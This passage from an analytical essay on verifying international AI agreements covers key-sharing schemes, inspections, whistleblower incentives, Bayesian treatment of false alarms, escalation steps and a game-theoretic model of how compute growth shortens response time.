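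The mixed form seems the best of the three for the invented state. Repeating a sample of the regulator's visits would expose a regulator that had been lenient with Firm C, and it would require far fewer foreign inspectors than direct supervision of every site. But the sample can't include a hall the regulator never visited, so the body would also need a right to go to places that appear in nobody's files.

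### Sharing the keys

If the regulator deposits encrypted records abroad, somebody has to hold the key. A host state that held it alone could refuse to open embarrassing records. If the international body held it alone, one corrupt official could read everything.

In 1979, Adi Shamir described a simple way to split a cryptographic key so that several holders have to cooperate to use it. Suppose the key is 7. The regulator picks a random number, such as 3, and gives holder number x the remainder when 7 + 3x is divided by 23. The first three holders get 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can work out the straight line through their points and recover the key, which is the line's value at x = 0. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could have any value at x = 0. Replacing the line with a curve raises the number of holders required. A dishonest regulator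 might hand out useless numbers, but later versions of the method let the holders check for this.

Harack and colleagues consider similar arrangements for licences that AI chips would need in order to run. They warn that requiring every key holder to agree gives each one a veto. With five keys in five places, destroying any one of them would prevent all future licences.

Suppose each of five holders has an independent 5% chance of losing its share or refusing to use it. A rule that requires all five works only 77% of the time (0.95^5), while a rule that requires any three works 99.9% of the time. The three-holder rule also protects secrets fairly well. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of being willing to misuse its share, the chance that three or more would do so is only about 0.1%. These figures don't hold if three of the holders are close allies who act together, so the choice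 of holders also matters.

For chip counts, the host state, the international body and three states from different alliances could each hold a share. The host would have a say but couldn't block access on its own. The host would surely demand more control over the weights of Firm B's model. In the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, nothing would normally enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if it feared an attack.

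That right would protect Firm B's model from a raid, but would let the host destroy evidence just before a test. An agreement could treat a wipe like a broken seal in a nuclear store and require the host to explain it and repeat the test. Harack and colleagues suggest placing such centres in several countries, so that no country could win concessions by threatening to close the only one.

### What inspectors carry home

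Harack and colleagues would rely mostly on automated checks because a computer's memory, unlike an inspector's, can be wiped after a test. They would call in people when those checks couldn't settle a dispute. An assessor inside the neutral centre would study the evidence and send out one bit per judgment, either "compliant" or "not compliant". The signal could be as simple as a flag that both sides watch from outside the building.

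Assessors might then have to stay out of government and leading AI firms for several years. Harack and colleagues also describe a harsher version, in which assessors live and work in isolation for years, but consider it unworkable in most cases. Even judgments that reveal only one bit each can add up, and ten would have been enough to identify a single silo in the missile field that worried Simmons.

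Inspection teams drawn from several states would make it harder for one government to write a biased report, but each extra nationality adds another way for secrets to leak. This risk seems acceptable when inspectors are counting chips. For inspecting the models themselves, a small team and an automated test would be safer.

Governments that pass on tips have secrets to protect as well. Trager and colleagues describe how the IAEA protected intelligence from states after it began accepting it in the 1990s. It had staff sign non-disclosure agreements, let only a few people see the material and punished leaks. States could also brief the director general privately. If a government says that Firm A has a hidden hall but won't show the photograph, the body should treat the claim as a reason to investigate, not as a finding.

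### Employees who talk to inspectors

Some forbidden work may leave almost no trace outside the building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states could verify a ban on research that makes the most advanced AI systems more capable. It cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Satellites would not detect work on eight chips, but a colleague might notice it.

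Of the 28 mechanisms that Scher lists, whistleblowing and intelligence gathering look the most effective against secret projects. Whistleblowers would need a secure, possibly anonymous channel and a good reason to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, an employee whose tip led to a $50 million fine for Firm A would receive $5–15 million. If the hidden hall belonged to the government, an offer of asylum for the employee and their family might matter more.

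Employees should be able to report directly to the international body. An employee of Firm C who thinks the regulator is too friendly with the company can hardly report this to the regulator. The body would also need to keep the employee's name from member states, including the one that benefits from the tip.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, a right that chemical weapons inspectors already have. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect researchers from bullying by foreign inspectors, but few people would accuse their own government with its officials in the room. Baker and colleagues proposed that whistleblowers meet the verifier privately during regular visits to a building it controls. Similar meetings would make it easier for researchers to speak freely.

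Scher proposes international warrants for searches of offices and computers. Each search would need approval from a judge whose appointment the host state had accepted, so neither a lenient local court nor a hostile foreign agency would decide alone. Firms could also keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs for inspectors to request. This is less intrusive than placing permanent auditors in the company, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978, but it gives weaker evidence.

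A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different parts of a firm regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, but it would increase the number of people who had to lie.

All these powers could be abused. Scher warns that governments might use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, while warrants and monitoring of employees' computers carry much more.

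### What an alarm proves

A tip or a mismatched figure can be a false alarm. Suppose 5% of states cheat, and a check catches 60% of the cheats but wrongly flags 10% of honest states. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how well such checks would work for AI. Out of 2,000 hypothetical states, 100 would cheat and 1,900 would be honest.

| Result | Cheating states | Honest states | Chance that a state with this result is cheating |
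|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 60 | 190 | 24% |
| Two independent alarms | 36 | 19 | 65% |
| One clean result | 40 | 1,710 | 2.3% |

The same calculation for one alarm in terms of probabilities is

0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

After a single alarm, the estimated chance that a state is cheating is almost five times as high as before, but about three in four flagged states are honest. A clean result lowers that chance from 5% to 2.3%, which is some reassurance but far from proof, because the check misses 40 of the 100 cheats.

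The 65% figure holds only if errors in the two checks are independent. Suppose the manufacturer wrote the wrong buyer on an invoice, and the customs office copied it. Firm A's chip count would then conflict with both the sales records and the customs records, but a single mistake would have caused both alarms. If the second check always repeats the first one's result, the chance of cheating stays at 24% after the second alarm.

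Partial dependence is nearly as damaging. Suppose the second check catches 60% of the cheats the first one caught, but also flags half of the honest states the first one wrongly flagged. Both checks then flag 36 cheats and 95 honest states, so a state flagged by both has only about a 27% chance of cheating. A power meter reading would support the sales records much better than a customs form copied from the same invoice.

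Separate checks can also come back clean because they share a weakness. If two inspection teams both work from the regulator's list of sites, both will miss any data hall that isn't on it. Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and that states can combine independent ways of catching violations to reach the certainty they want. Combining methods helps to the extent that a host would have to defeat each one separately.

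Two governments can also honestly draw different conclusions from the same alarm. An ally that thought the invented state had a 1% chance of cheating should raise its estimate to about 6% after one alarm, while a rival that started at 20% should go to 60%. The body can narrow this disagreement by looking for more evidence, but not by announcing the same alarm again.

### From a question to a sanction

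An AI agreement could set out a fixed sequence of responses, so the body wouldn't have to improvise each time. The steps and deadlines below are an invented example, based partly on practice in other fields.

1. The body asks the regulator in confidence where the 8,000 chips went, and allows two weeks for an answer. A public accusation at this stage would usually be unfair, since most states with one alarm are honest. Firm A may have resold the chips or left them in their crates.
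2. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the body gets two weeks to examine the source records, including invoices, disposal certificates and the regulator's inspection notes. It compares them with the hashes that the regulator logged earlier. If Firm A says it sold the chips abroad, the body also asks the buyer's regulator.
3. Inspectors visit the suspected hall within another week, at 24 hours' notice. Firm A may cover screens and equipment that would reveal secrets, but the inspectors have to be able to count the chips and read the power meter.
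4. Within a month of the visit, the body's governing board decides whether the state has broken the agreement. It separates an honest mistake from concealment, and records any refusal of access as a violation in itself.
5. If the violation is serious, the state loses its certificate. The decision lists what it must do to get the certificate back.
6. Other members restrict trade in AI products and chips until it has done so.

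States have not used their right to request surprise inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, which suggests that inspection is the step most likely to fail. Requesting a surprise inspection is an open accusation. An AI body could make this less awkward by choosing some short-notice visits at random, so that neither the host nor its neighbours would know whether the inspectors suspected anything.

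The first four steps take up to 65 days. In that time the hidden hall could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The body should therefore be able to ask for a temporary measure, such as a seal on the hall's power supply, as soon as it has good reason to suspect that the hall exists. Firm A would lose money if the suspicion proved wrong, so the agreement might have to provide for compensation.

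For the final step, Trager and colleagues propose that members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. Members could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. The proposal draws on existing export-control groups, whose members tell each other about their decisions so that a buyer refused by one member can't simply go to another. Enforcement would be harder than for most goods, because software can be sent across a border without passing through a port.

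Countries are often reluctant to impose sanctions because each would rather let another bear the losses. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that states write the trade restrictions into their own law as a condition of getting a certificate. The restrictions would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to persuade the others to change the rules. The arrangement might break down if a few countries with large markets left.

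It also punishes the wrong firms. The certificate belongs to the state, so Firms B and C would lose their foreign customers because of Firm A's hidden hall. This risk would give them a strong reason to press the government for honest reports, but an employee who discovered the hall might keep quiet to protect the country's industry. Fining Firm A and letting the body suspend only part of the certificate would be fairer and might bring in more tips.

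Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a more forceful option, in which states jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop its use by withholding them. No such system exists, and Finke assumes an early agreement would have to do without it. Great powers' main reason to comply would then be the damage to their reputation if others caught them cheating.

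### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

Any sequence of responses has to finish before the cheating succeeds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that deadline changes in an agreement between two rival states to pause the development of advanced AI. In the model, both states continue safety research and keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months.

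Suppose one state is six months behind another when a pause in AI development begins. If it secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than six months because the laggard learns partly from the leader's advances, and has less to learn as the gap closes. If it waited a year before cheating, it would have many more chips and need only 8.61 months, and after two years it would need 5.74. The leader would then have less than half as long to respond, even though the gap in ability hadn't changed.

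To keep cheating unattractive, monitoring has to get faster. In Gan's model, monitors who discover cheating at an average rate of m findings per month have a chance of 1 − e^(−mw) of doing so within w months. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m ≥ ξ / w

where ξ measures the temptation to cheat. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to successful cheating and 1.0 to an open race, which gives

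ξ = ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

At the start, the time to respond, w, is 12 months, and the monitors need a rate, m, of about 0.032 findings per month. After two years they need about 0.067. Each state gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27m, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The states will therefore accept enough monitoring only if w is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The time to respond falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on the states would rather race than accept enough monitoring.

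A slow response brings that date forward considerably.

| Monitoring cost | Delay before the other state can respond | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 31.8 |
| Gan's main example | None | 18.9 |
| Gan's main example | 1 month | 14.8 |
| Gan's main example | 2 months | 10.9 |
| Double | None | Never |

If the 65 days from the first letter to the formal finding count as delay, they would shorten the agreement by about eight months. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would be an even bigger problem, because it could close a six-month gap in ability in 4.4 months. At the main example's monitoring cost, the agreement then couldn't hold even at the start.

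The dates shouldn't be read as forecasts, because Gan chose the values of cooperation, cheating and racing for illustration and fixed the time to respond to cheating by the leader at 12 months in the main example. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss, although in the simulation the leader still reaches the final level of ability first. The monitoring at the start is only just enough to deter cheating, since a state that cheated would not be discovered in time in about 68% of cases.

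Real checks produce false alarms, so the most important assumption here, that every finding is true, does not hold. If a check wrongly flags an honest state 10% of the time, and inspectors run it on two honest states every quarter, there is a 57% chance of at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.9^8). States that resumed development after every alarm would probably destroy the agreement even though all of them had complied with it.

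Waiting for two independent alarms cuts that chance to about 8%, but it also lowers the share of cheats caught in each round from 60% to 36%. Requests for clarification also reduce false accusations, but they take time that Gan's model suggests the states may not have. The best solution is probably to do the slow work in advance. If the source records are already abroad and the inspectors have standing visas, the body might finish in two weeks what would otherwise take two months.

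### Refusals, politics and small states

Powerful states may refuse to cooperate. Trager and colleagues note that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly agree that other countries shouldn't get nuclear weapons, but that their interests diverge more on AI. Each can veto sanctions in the Council. Other countries might also hesitate to restrict trade with the United States or China over a refusal, just as they might after a bad audit.

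This objection is largely right about sanctions, but if one of two great powers cheats, the other can also respond directly by resuming its own development, as in Gan's model. The threat to do so has to be believable. A government that thought a race was likely to end in catastrophe might prefer to stay paused, and a rival that knew this could cheat without fear of that response. Third countries could make no comparable threat.

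Harack and colleagues suggest another way to deter states from leaving. The two powers could gradually move some of their chips, in equal steps, to neutral data centres abroad, and a state that left the agreement would risk losing them. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before it withdraws, because the fastest construction of a very large data centre so far took about that long. Four months is also a little shorter than the 5.74 months that remain in Gan's example after two years.

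Accusations may also be political. A government could use a complaint to damage a competitor or to get its engineers into a rival's laboratory. Trager and colleagues expect that some states would see monitoring this way. Random selection of sites makes such abuse harder. So would a rule that an accusation can lead to a formal finding only if there is evidence from two independent sources, with the accuser supplying at most one.

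The IAEA reserves board seats for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues think an AI body could do something similar while still giving other states a say. The states with the most to hide would then have permanent seats, so they should at least have to stand aside when the board votes on their own case.

Small states may be unable to judge the evidence themselves. A minister who receives a signed report about hashes, utilisation and customs codes may end up believing whichever great power is the closer ally. The body could help by publishing how often each of its checks misses a cheat and how often it flags an honest state. With those two rates and an estimate of how common cheating is, an official can repeat the 24% calculation on a calculator.

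Such figures would have to come from exercises in which volunteers hid chips and inspectors tried to find them, and they might overstate the inspectors' success if the volunteers hid the chips badly. Small states could also pool their money to hire experts who work for none of the great powers. Aviation offers a precedent for training. After auditors found problems in the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.
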